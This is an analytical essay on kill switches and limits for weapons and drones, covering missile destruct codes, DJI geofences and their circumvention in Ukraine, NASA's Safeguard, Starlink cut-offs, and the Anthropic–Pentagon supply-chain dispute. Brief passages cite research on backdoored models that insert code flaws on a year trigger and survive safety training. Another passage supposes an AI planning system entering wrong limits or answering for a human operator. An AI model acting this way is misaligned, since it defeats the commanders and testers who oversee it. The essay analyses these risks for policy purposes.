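The codes would have to change from time to time, and each new one would have to be sent between the missile field and the control center. Frankel proposed protecting the new code with a one-time pad, a second random number that both places already held. For a six-digit code of 011010 and a pad of 110110, the sender writes 1 wherever the digits match and 0 wherever they differ, which gives 010011. The receiver compares 010011 with the same pad in the same way and recovers 011010. An eavesdropper who sees only 010011 cannot work out the code, because every possible code is equally consistent with it. The method is secure as long as nobody steals the pad or uses it twice.

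Mathematics cannot rule out theft of the codes by an insider. Frankel argued that a spy at one missile field could compromise only a small part of the force. The danger was greater in a central command post that held many codes, so he suggested storing groups of codes in separate places and splitting each code into pieces, with a minimum number needed to rebuild it. He conceded that no general principle could reduce the risk of espionage to zero. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, told him that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk".

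Frankel answered Bundy by proposing a "disable code" that would switch off the destruct receivers. Leaders could send it once they had irreversibly decided to attack, even before the launch order. No remote command could switch the receivers back on, so stolen destruct codes would then be useless. The receivers would stay on in peacetime and during a crisis, when an unauthorized launch was the main concern.

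This is his best reply, because a stolen disable code would only return the missile to its condition today, when it cannot be destroyed by command after launch. But if an attack had already damaged communications, the disable code might not reach some missiles before launch, and any destruct codes a spy had obtained would still work against them. Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who supports a destruct command, writes that designers could make the chance of a leak infinitesimal. That is right about guessing the codes but too confident about espionage. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, and his recruits sold American cipher keys to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985.

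Frankel also found that retired submarine commanders disliked his idea less than code locks. A lock could stop a captain from firing, whereas a destruct command would destroy the missile after he had fired it and his part was over. The commanders still worried that extra parts would make the missile less reliable.

### Unauthorized launches and mistaken ones

Later supporters have worried about different dangers. Cole (2001) reports in *Strategic Weapons* that former senator Sam Nunn proposed in 2001 that nuclear powers fit their missiles with self-destruct devices in case a renegade officer or terrorists launched one, and that he thought this would be cheaper and more effective than missile defense. Von Hippel worries more that a president might order a launch on a false warning.

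That difference led to a confused exchange in 2024. Von Hippel had written that the United States had no system to deal with a mistaken or unauthorized launch. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, replied that launch centers can send "inhibit launch" orders, that the missiles have manual locks and safing pins, and that the Air Force pays teams to look for weaknesses. Von Hippel (2024), in *The Author Responds*, answered that he was writing about an authorized launch made in error. Costlow was right that von Hippel's original sentence went too far, but every safeguard Costlow listed acts before the missile leaves the silo, so none would help a president who discovered a mistake ten minutes after launch.

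For that purpose, Frankel's system would have to stay on after an authorized launch. He allowed for this by proposing that leaders not send the disable code after a launch on warning, which would give them about 20 minutes of flight time to check whether the attack was real. Critics could say that a president who thought a launch was reversible would order one on weaker evidence. Frankel dismissed this rather quickly, saying he saw little sign of such recklessness in nuclear history. If the United States launched all of its roughly 400 land-based missiles and the destruct command worked 99 times in 100, about four would still reach their targets.

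Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, want the Pentagon to include an abort link in Sentinel, the missile that will replace the Minuteman. They argue that two generations of officials have underestimated how well modern encryption can protect a radio channel. The military could load fresh codes just before launch, so an enemy with the full design would still lack the key. The link would work during the five minutes of powered flight and the next 20 to 25 minutes of coasting. During re-entry, hot gas around the warhead blocks radio signals, and only a few seconds might remain after that.

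They acknowledge that their proposal depends on the missile's electronics being free of tampering, and they point to the guarded government facility that makes the chips for American nuclear weapons. A destruct receiver built from the ordinary commercial chips in cheap drones would not have that protection.

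## Geofences on small drones

A geofence limits where a drone can fly. It works on the same principle as the automatic safety computer that destroys a rocket if the rocket leaves its permitted corridor, but usually without destroying the drone. US directives and draft treaty text include geographic limits for autonomous weapons, and SpaceX restricts where its Starlink satellite internet works, but makers of small civilian drones have the longest public record of storing boundaries on the aircraft.

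### How a fence works

A geofence combines a stored map, an estimate of the drone's position, a rule and an action. *Generating Airspace Geofence Boundary Layers in Wind* (Stevens and Atkins) defines the boundary as a polygon with minimum and maximum altitudes. The drone must either stay inside the polygon or keep out of it.

Software can check whether a drone is inside a geofence by drawing an imaginary line outward from the drone's position and counting how many times the line crosses the boundary. The drone is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. This works for a polygon of any shape, provided the boundary closes and does not cross itself.

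A moving drone needs room to stop, so a geofence has to act before the drone reaches the boundary. Stevens and Atkins add a warning line and an override line ahead of the boundary, at distances that depend on the drone's performance and on conditions such as wind. At the warning line, the drone might hover or turn back. If it continues to the override line, the geofence can force a landing or cut the motors.

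Cutting the motors of a drone with rotors makes it fall. If it is flying level at speed *v* and height *h*, and air resistance and wind are ignored, it travels forward *v*√(2*h*/*g*) before it hits the ground, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. At 5 meters per second and a height of 30 meters, that is

5 × √(2 × 30 / 9.8) ≈ 12 meters.

A drone without wings, flying at 100 kilometers per hour and a height of 100 meters, would travel about 125 meters forward as it fell after its motors were cut. A winged drone can glide much farther. If it glides ten meters forward for every meter it drops, it could travel a kilometer from the same height. Many loitering munitions have wings, so cutting the motor would be a poor way to keep them out of a town just beyond the boundary.

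### False navigation signals

Most small drones get their position from GPS or a similar satellite system. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so an enemy can drown them out, leaving the drone without a satellite position, or imitate them, giving it a wrong one. False signals might make a drone register open fields when it is over a city where it is forbidden to fly, and the geofence would not act.

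False signals can also make a drone's reported position fall inside a no-fly zone when the drone is nowhere near one, causing the fence to stop it. An enemy could stop an army's drones this way, which gives the army good reason to dislike such fences.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the drone can't determine its position. An enemy can bring down the drone by jamming satellite signals if it is programmed to end its flight, or disable the geofence the same way if it is programmed to keep flying.

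### DJI's no-fly zones

The Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, introduced no-fly zones in 2013 to keep its customers' drones away from places such as airports and prisons. Schroth (2016), in *DJI releases public beta of GEO*, described the next version as "programmatically preventing drones from flying into zones where they don't belong", with overrides in certain situations. For the most restricted zones, operators, including fire and police departments, had to apply to DJI and wait for a person to review the request. Colorado's *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance* gave those departments a model letter to send.

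In 2017, DJI used a geofence to make most of Iraq and Syria a no-fly zone for its drones because fighters there were using them to drop explosives, according to TweakTown's *Ukraine wants DJI to ground its drones used by Russia*. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's vice prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked the company to ground the drones that Russians were flying. DJI offered to geofence all of Ukraine, Fortune (2022) reported. This would have grounded Ukraine's own DJI drones as well, because a geofence applies to every DJI drone in an area, regardless of who owns it.

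### Altered software in Ukraine

DJI stopped selling to Russia and Ukraine, but their forces kept buying its drones through third parties and changed the software. One early Ukrainian change hid the pilot's location rather than altering the geofence. DJI's drones broadcast their identity and the pilot's location, and Russian troops used a DJI receiver called AeroScope to find pilots and shell them. In May 2022, Ukrainian operators found a program that turned off the broadcast, an officer told C4ISRNET (2022).

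Russian developers went further with software called 1001, which removes the manufacturer's flight limits and makes the drone more resistant to false satellite signals, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. The developers' figures are hard to check. In 2024 they claimed to have altered more than 90,000 drones, about 7,500 a month, but the analyst Samuel Bendett told DroneXL (2024) that he doubted it. By March 2025 they were claiming about 200,000, which would mean their monthly output had roughly doubled. Even if the true figure is a tenth of that, thousands of drones have flown in combat without the manufacturer's geofence.

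The altered software has its own weak point, the central servers that send it to the laptops service centers use to install it. In 2025 unidentified hackers broke into the servers, put false messages on the laptops' screens and shut the system down. The developers said the software was intact but told operators to disconnect the laptops. The shutdown presumably delayed installation on new drones but did not ground those that already had the software.

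### From locked zones to warnings

On 13 January 2025 DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones on most of its drones in the United States. Once an operator accepts an update in the flight app, the zones become "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app displays an alert but lets the drone fly. DJI had begun making the same change in Britain and several European Union countries a year earlier (DJI 2025).

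DJI mainly argued that aviation law makes the operator responsible for a flight. In a reply to critics, it wrote that regulators had had more than a decade to require geofences and had instead chosen measures such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a license plate. The old system also caused delays, because an operator who got instant permission from the FAA to fly near an airport could still have to wait for DJI to unlock the drone. DJI's zones around airports did not always match the FAA's.

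Brendan Schulman, DJI's former policy head, objected that geofencing had a record of improving safety, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. Engadget added that some light drones can fly with Remote ID off, and cited a drone that had just collided with a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. The collision illustrates the danger, but it happened before the policy changed. A commentator in Commercial UAV News disputed DJI's claim that Remote ID makes the rules much easier to enforce.

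DJI said that Europe had shown no evidence of increased risk, but gave no figures. It also insisted that the system had always been for education, never enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with its complaint, in the same reply, about how long operators waited for an unlocking license. The critics are probably right about careless pilots, since a locked zone stops someone who has not read the map and a warning may not. The war had already shown that locked zones were weak against determined users.

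How DJI made the change matters more for weapons than why. The company used its update channel to turn a locked boundary into a warning on drones that customers already owned, without anyone having to bypass the geofence.

Since January 2026, DJI drones with a European class label have used only each country's official maps, and DJI has deleted its own zone data for them, according to benchmark.pl's *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA*. Before the change, some owners could not take off where the law allowed them to fly. Pilots can now more easily take off by mistake where flying is illegal, and Centrum.cz's *Zelená na mapě DJI neznamená povolený let* warns Czech pilots that a flight is not legal just because the drone will take off.

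DJI says that its newer drones are harder to alter. In May 2026 it published the results of a five-month test that it had authorized the American security firm OnDefend to carry out (DJI, 2026). The testers failed in every attempt to modify the built-in software of two models bought from shops and dealers. This is some evidence of improvement, but the test covered only two models, and DJI chose to publicize it. Five months later, DJI warned customers about a pirated copy of its flight app that lets drones take off in closed zones and switches off Remote ID (Seyfferth, 2026, *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt*). The warning implies that DJI's genuine software still blocks takeoff in some places.

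### A fence in a separate box

Like lost-link routines, geofences on commercial drones usually run on the same computer as the autopilot, and most also rely entirely on satellites for their position. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia designed a device called Safeguard to avoid both problems. Young, Dill and colleagues described it in *SAFEGUARD* in 2017.

Safeguard is a separate unit with its own position sources. Before flight, the operator loads it with the boundaries and some data on how the drone moves. During flight, it calculates how far the drone would travel if its power failed and adjusts the warning and termination lines to match. The warning goes to the autopilot, which can then turn the drone around. The termination signal bypasses the autopilot and goes to a separate mechanism that can release a parachute or cut power to the motors.

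The engineers kept the device simple so that they could check it thoroughly. It uses two different methods to determine whether the drone is inside the boundary. The engineers verified the algorithms with mathematical proof software and found awkward polygon shapes that the first versions might have mishandled.

In one flight test, a drone repeatedly crossed a boundary while Safeguard recorded its signals without acting on them. Young and colleagues found no false alarms or missed crossings. In another test, the flight plan led straight into a forbidden area above a road junction, and the drone "bounced" away from it three times. The engineers then simulated a failed autopilot that ignored the warnings, and Safeguard triggered a landing before the drone reached the forbidden area.

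### Cutting the motors

Forcing a landing spares the drone, but it does not test whether the device can cut power to the motors. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes 48 flights in preparation for a public competition, two of which ended with Safeguard cutting that power. When Safeguard signaled a termination, a small explosive cutter severed the wire to the motors. The autopilot kept its power and could record the fall.

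In the first of these tests, the drone was supposed to finish a search pattern and then fly toward the boundary. Instead, when the operator switched it to automatic flight, it suddenly climbed, went into an emergency landing and drifted with the wind toward a different side of the test area. The safety pilot tried to regain control, but Safeguard cut the motors first, and the drone came down inside the boundary. This is better evidence than a staged breach because the fault was unplanned.

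The second drone flew at the boundary as intended, at 4.9 meters per second and a height of 28.5 meters. The formula for a falling drone gives about 12 meters of forward travel, but the drone went about 15 because the wind and the slowing propellers carried it further. It landed in a net, damaged but "potentially repairable", according to NASA's *Crashing into Safe Autonomous Flight*. The first drone had traveled about 6 meters further than the formula predicted. Geuther and colleagues recommended an extra margin of 10 meters for the competition.

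By the method used earlier for dud bomblets, two successful power cuts show only that the failure rate is below 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Adding eight rehearsals, in which the signal lit a lamp or cut a dummy wire, lowers that limit to 26 percent. The true rate is probably much lower, given how carefully the engineers checked the software, but showing this through flight tests alone would require thousands of drones.

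Safeguard also ended the flight if either of its two GPS sources failed or if they disagreed too much. This permission-based approach is sensible over a city, but at the front in Ukraine, jamming would repeatedly bring down the army's own drones. The 2017 prototype had paired GPS with a network of ground transmitters, but both sources in the 2020 tests relied on GPS, so false signals could mislead them in the same way and pass the check.

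### What became of Safeguard

NASA planned to hold the competition in August 2020 but postponed it. The agency had already been looking for companies to license the technology while the patent was pending, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NASA seeks companies to commercialize its Safeguard no-fly zone technology*. Two years after the crash tests, it was still seeking licensees through a notice titled *TECHNOLOGY TRANSFER OPPORTUNITY* (2022), which closed in March 2023. It is unclear whether any company took a license.

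Langley's later plans may reflect how little Safeguard was used. *Safety Case for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (Coldsnow, Glaab and colleagues, 2023) sets out the safety measures for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight at the center. Its summary lists a commercial off-the-shelf geofence and two NASA systems, one for avoiding aircraft and one for choosing a safe landing site, but does not name Safeguard. It does keep Safeguard's principle by requiring an independent system that can interrupt commands from the onboard automation.

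The lack of demand would not be surprising, because a separate box adds weight and cost, and a false alarm can destroy the drone. No regulator had required drone owners to buy one, and the largest manufacturer was moving toward warnings.

Like a code lock on its own circuit, Safeguard would keep working if the drone's flight software were changed, but it enforces whatever boundary someone loads into it. NASA's data checks are meant to catch corrupted or outdated coordinates, and they would not detect that an AI system had drawn the boundary around the wrong town.

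### Navigating by camera

A drone can also find its position by matching its camera's view of the ground to stored images or a terrain map. Between matches, it uses motion sensors and shifts in the camera's picture to estimate how far it has moved. Errors in these estimates build up until the next match corrects them. Fog, snow, darkness and open water make matching harder, as does shelling that has changed the landscape since the stored images were taken.

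False satellite signals don't affect a position worked out entirely in this way, so a geofence that uses it is much harder to spoof by radio. The makers of the Russian drones that struck Zaporizhzhia could in principle have added a boundary to the terrain images on board.

The drawback is that matching images takes a fairly powerful computer, and a cheap drone has room for only one, so the fence again has to run on the computer that flies the drone. Anyone who could replace that computer's software could falsify the position as well as delete the boundary.

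Moving the fence to a separate device solves only part of this problem. If the device gets its position from the main computer, a false position defeats it. If it has its own camera and image-matching software, it becomes heavier and more expensive, and it loses the simplicity that let NASA's engineers prove their algorithms worked.

A cheaper compromise would be a simple device that compares the position from its own satellite receiver with the camera-based position from the main computer and ends the flight if they don't match. An attacker would then have to falsify both positions consistently to get the drone past the boundary. But satellite jamming would still ground the drone, and armies adopted camera navigation largely so that drones could keep flying despite jamming.

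## Switches held by suppliers

DJI could change the geofence on drones it had already sold because it still controlled their software updates. Suppliers of heavier weapons, and of the networks and AI models that armies use, sometimes keep similar power. The supplier is a good place to keep a switch because an enemy who captures a tank does not also capture the supplier's keys. But the tank's owner then has to trust the supplier during a war.

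### Weapons that expire

In June 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and three army divisions' worth of American equipment, including helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. The United States was soon bombing weapons it had supplied. In Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed building heavy weapons, such as tanks and anti-aircraft missiles, that would stop working after a set date unless they had received a coded "renew" signal from a satellite. The signals would go out routinely unless someone had stolen the weapon. He cited the permissive action links on nuclear weapons as evidence that such locks are practical.

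In Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, he said he preferred an expiry date to a stop signal because an enemy who hacked a stop signal could disable an army's tanks. An enemy who hacked the renewals could only keep a tank working past its date. He is right about forged signals, but an enemy could still disable the tank by jamming genuine renewals until its date passed.

Zittrain did not specify how long a permission should last. If each permission lasted 90 days and the satellites renewed it weekly, an enemy would have to block twelve renewals in a row to disable a tank, but thieves could use a stolen tank for up to 90 days. ISIS took the Mosul Dam about eight weeks after it took the city, so tanks renewed just before Mosul fell would still have worked at the dam. With a 30-day permission, those tanks would have stopped working about four weeks before ISIS took the dam,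 but an enemy could have disabled the Iraqi army's own tanks with only a month of jamming.

Zittrain thought the easiest choice was to let the army that received the weapons hold the switch. Iraq's government could then have disabled the tanks it lost. If the supplying government held the switch, weapons would become "a service rather than a product", and he expected many buyers to go elsewhere. He also imagined giving the switch to the United Nations Security Council, although he thought vetoes would usually stop the council from using it.

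He also worried that the switch might fail when needed or, worse, that an enemy might trigger it. Governments that trusted the switch, he thought, might hand out more weapons, which would leave everyone worse off if thieves learned to bypass it. He accepted that someone who has a weapon can eventually break its lock, and hoped only to make this slow and expensive. He told Johnson and Alluri (2015), in *Should weapons have a kill switch?*, that the switch should be open rather than secret and that buyers would have to agree to it.

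The security specialist Bruce Schneier linked to the essay in his blog post *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), and most of the readers who commented disliked the idea. One pointed out that missiles can sit in bunkers switched off for twenty years, so nothing inside them can keep track of the date. Another expected an enemy to bribe or hack someone at the contractor and send a false stop order. He thought soldiers would disable the switches after the first such attack.

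These ideas came from blog comments, and nobody had tested them. The objection about clocks still seems serious for missiles. A missile could get the date from a signed satellite message when a soldier switched it on, but it would be useless if the signal was jammed or the soldier had no time to wait for it. Tanks and helicopters have batteries and regular servicing, so the problem is smaller for them.

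One reader thought a kill switch could work only in a weapon so dependent on software that bypassing the switch would be pointless. He gave the F-35 fighter as an example and asked which country would buy a weapon that the United States could disarm at any time.

### Starlink near Crimea

The best evidence on supplier switches comes from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. Ukraine's armed forces have relied on it since 2022 to coordinate troops and control drones. A terminal can't work without the satellites, so SpaceX can remotely end service in an area or to a particular terminal.

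In September 2022, Ukrainian naval drones carrying explosives lost their connection on the way to attack Russian ships at Sevastopol in Crimea. SpaceX's Starlink coverage had never been on near the coast, and Elon Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage there, but later corrected this.

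The correction matters to the argument about Musk's conduct, but the drones stopped either way. A supplier that decides where a service works can block an attack by doing nothing. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered an actual shutdown in September 2022, in parts of southern Ukraine where Ukrainian troops were advancing. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

### The approved list of February 2026

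Russian forces were also using Starlink, on terminals they had obtained through unofficial channels, and began fitting terminals to drones in large numbers. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, this let small drones fly further because their pilots no longer depended on a direct radio link, and Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian supply routes in January 2026.

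SpaceX and Ukraine's defense ministry responded in two steps. According to DroneXL (2026), the network first cut the connection of terminals moving faster than about 75 to 90 kilometers per hour. This disconnected fast drones, but not slow ones or terminals in Russian trenches and command posts. The second step was a whitelist. *Russian drones use Starlink* (Brodkin, 2026) reports the ministry's announcement that "only verified and registered terminals" would work in Ukraine.

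Military units submitted lists of their Starlink terminals. Civilians registered at public service centers, and companies were to use a government website, according to UNN's *Whitelisted Starlinks are working*. SpaceX's network then cut off every terminal that wasn't on the list. The Institute for the Study of War dates the block to 1 February and OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, to 5 February, probably because the two steps took effect on different days.

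This is a permission-based design. Because the list was based on who had registered each terminal, it could distinguish between the two armies' terminals even when they were identical and in the same village, which DJI's location-based geofence could not do.

The block on unregistered Starlink terminals also cut off some Ukrainian troops. Many soldiers used terminals they had bought privately, and Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defense minister, acknowledged problems for units that had not promptly submitted those terminals for registration. Even units that had registered might have to wait, because officials updated the list only once a day, according to Ukrinform's *Verified Starlink terminals operational as Russian access blocked*. Ukraine did not publish how many of its own terminals lost service.

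Registration was also weak because it recorded a name but could not show who held the terminal. Within about two weeks, Ukraine's office for prisoners of war warned that Russians were threatening prisoners' families to make them register terminals, a tactic that did not require breaking any encryption.

### What the cut-off achieved

Beskrestnov claimed that Russian troop control had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many areas. A source in Ukraine's General Staff reported only that there were fewer attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Russian accounts confirm at least that the terminals stopped working. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* quotes a pro-Russian military channel on a "massive failure of terminals" along the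 front.

The Insider's *No connection* reports that Ukrainian forces retook more than 200 square kilometers after the cut-off, in their most successful offensive since the summer of 2023. It is hard to say how much the cut-off contributed, since an offensive also depends on troops, weather and what the enemy is doing elsewhere. OSW agreed that Russian communications had deteriorated but reported in the same week that Russian forces were still gaining ground around Kostiantynivka and Kupiansk. The cut-off clearly hurt the Russian army, but the claim that the army's control of its troops collapsed goes too far.

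The effect was also likely to fade. In *'Don't believe in fairy tales'* (Post, 2026), a Ukrainian deputy battalion commander said that Russian drone pilots had gone back to passing information by radio, which he could intercept. He added that Russia had its own alternatives to Starlink and just needed time to expand them. One candidate was mesh radio, which has a shorter range than Starlink, but which no outside supplier can turn off.

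A supplier can disable only weapons that depend on it to operate. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia five months later had no link to an operator, so a Starlink cut-off would not have affected it. Cutting off an enemy's communications also gives it another reason to build weapons that work without them.

### The F-35

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. Politicians and commentators in Europe began to ask whether Washington could also disable the F-35s it had sold to allies. The American office that runs the F-35 program denied that the aircraft has a kill switch. Switzerland's defense ministry and Belgium's chief of defense also rejected the idea.

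The denials are probably true, though outsiders cannot prove them because most buyers cannot inspect all of the aircraft's software. If an ally found a hidden switch, the discovery would do enormous damage to American arms sales, and an enemy who found it first could ground the American fleet too. The United States also has little need for such a switch.

The F-35 relies on files that describe enemy radars and other threats. American laboratories, mainly at a base in Florida, help prepare most of these files for foreign buyers. The aircraft also needs spare parts from a shared international pool and maintenance-tracking software. If the United States stopped supplying these, foreign F-35s could still fly at first, but over the following weeks more of them would be waiting for parts, and their pilots would have increasingly outdated information about the enemy. Israel negotiated unusual freedom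 to install its own software and service its own F-35s, which suggests it took this dependence seriously.

A country can hold out for decades against a supplier that withholds parts. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran before the 1979 revolution and stopped supplying parts after it. Iran kept part of the fleet flying for more than four decades by stripping some aircraft for parts, smuggling in other parts and making its own copies. An F-35 would be harder to keep up to date because it depends much more on software. Even so, withholding parts would take months or years to weaken a fleet, so it can't be used to stop an aircraft immediately.

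### Can an AI company switch off a model in use?

In 2026 the Pentagon was worried about one of its suppliers, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems.

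The Pentagon's case rested partly on the claim that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Emil Michael, the official who was also negotiating the contract, made this claim in a memo of 2 March, and government lawyers repeated it in court that month. They wrote that Anthropic might act "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that its red lines were being crossed (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*).

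In an April filing, Anthropic denied having a "kill switch" or being able to see how the Pentagon used a deployed model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports that the denial applied to Claude in classified military networks.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the technical details. Anthropic hands the finished model to the Pentagon or its contractor, keeps no access to it, and cannot see users' prompts. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot send it a small update as it could with ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before the Pentagon decides whether to install it. One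 safeguard scores prompts for risk, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

The government offered no evidence against this account. By 24 March Michael had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and wrote only about the risk in new versions. Government lawyers later told Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would secretly alter a future model before delivering it.

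A supplier could attempt that. Lin observed that many other suppliers of military software could too, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. She found no sign that Anthropic had tried or planned to do it, and no evidence that the Pentagon's own testing would miss it. Research outside the case gives some reason to doubt that testing would always work. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have seen nothing wrong.

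Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and that the designation before her was illegal. But the Pentagon had issued a second designation under another law, and Anthropic was challenging that one in the federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026). On 25 September that court upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" so that it would not do work the Pentagon considered authorized, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and held that the company's motive did not matter. The majority did not find that Anthropic could access a deployed model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals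 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the majority's reading could make almost any government contractor a supply chain risk (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case.

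Neither court found that Anthropic could switch off a model already running on a military network. Both accepted that a supplier shapes a model before delivery, but they differed over whether the law lets the Pentagon treat that as a threat. A model shaped this way can refuse certain work without any message from the supplier. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin saw no evidence of malice.

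All of this is true only if the model runs on computers the customer controls. If an army used a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier could end the service as easily as SpaceX disconnects a terminal.

The dispute also involved a procedural switch, the need to ask the supplier for permission. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. Lin treated this as an offer to relax the contract, while Michael saw it as an "approval role" in military operations. The company could not have enforced the limit technically, but a commander who needed an exception and meant to obey the contract would still have had to wait for the company to respond.

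### Why states resist a switch that someone else holds

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. European buyers of the F-35 had a similar worry about Washington a year earlier. Neither concern depended on proof of a secret switch, because a supplier that might refuse at a critical moment has leverage even if it never does.

A country considering Zittrain's lock also has to weigh the risk of capture against the risk of losing the supplier's support. Suppose it estimates a 10 percent chance that an enemy will capture a twentieth of its tanks, and a 2 percent chance that the supplier will withhold renewals during a war, which would disable all of them. On average, the lock would deny the enemy 0.5 percent of the tanks and deprive the country of 2 percent. The lock would be worthwhile only if a tank in enemy hands did at least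 four times as much harm as a disabled one. The average also doesn't reflect the worst outcome, in which a refusal stops the whole fleet at once, whereas captured tanks are usually lost a few at a time.

An army's weapons can be disabled even when the supplier is not hostile. The supplier's signing key might be stolen, its government might order it to use the switch, or it might leave a legitimate user off its list of approved users, as happened to some Ukrainian troops with Starlink. Keeping the switch abroad protects it from disloyal officers and compromised computers in the army, but exposes the army to all the supplier's weaknesses as well as its own.

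States accept such switches when they have no good alternative. Ukraine kept using Starlink after Musk's refusal in 2022 because nothing else offered comparable service at the front. The Pentagon declared Anthropic an unacceptable risk but gave itself about six months to remove Claude from its systems. Countries with more time and money try to make the weapon themselves, or at least bargain for the right to maintain it, as Israel did.

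## What military policy and international law require

American policy now rejects kill switches held by suppliers, at least on AI systems that American forces depend on. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, President Trump told the national security agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable or degrade such a system. Suppliers also may not materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon's older Directive 3000.09 contains the main rules on how American commanders can stop their own weapons, and it leaves most of the engineering to designers. Treaties require self-destruct mechanisms in some mines and submunitions, but no treaty in force requires a kill switch in autonomous weapons generally.

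### Limits of time and place

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the period and area that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

Suppose a commander sends a drone with the Harpy's nine hours of endurance to attack radars inside a 20-kilometer square during the next two hours. If the drone has found no radar by then, it has to stop searching or ask for new instructions. If jamming has cut its link, it cannot ask and has to stop. The clause works somewhat like an expiring permission, except that the commander sets the time limit once, before launch.

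A weapon can stay within these limits and still attack something the operator never had in mind. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not specify how tightly bounded a group of targets must be, so it is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one, even inside its assigned area.

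The clause also relies on software to relay the commander's intentions to the weapon. An AI system that ran the mission-planning software could enter nine hours instead of two. It might also answer the drone's request for operator input. The directive defines an operator as a person, but the clause does not require the weapon to verify that a person sent the reply. The directive's general cybersecurity requirements would cover a forged reply from an outsider, but perhaps not one from a system that is supposed to be on the network.

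### Deactivation and tampering

Designers must give trained operators "clear procedures" to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. The directive defines operator-supervised weapons, which choose their own targets while a person watches, more strictly, requiring that the operator be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has malfunctioned.

In February 2020, the defense secretary adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable", commits the Pentagon to being able to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a weapon that misbehaves.

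None of these clauses specifies a device, so a designer could satisfy them with a button on the operator's screen that sends a message over the ordinary command link. The directive does not require a dedicated receiver for safety commands, like those missiles carry on test ranges, or a separate unit like NASA's Safeguard.

The rule on tampering requires hardware and software to have anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that could result from an unintended attack or from "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". This gives officials a reason to protect a long-range missile better than a small drone, although thousands of small drones running the same software could together do more damage than one missile.

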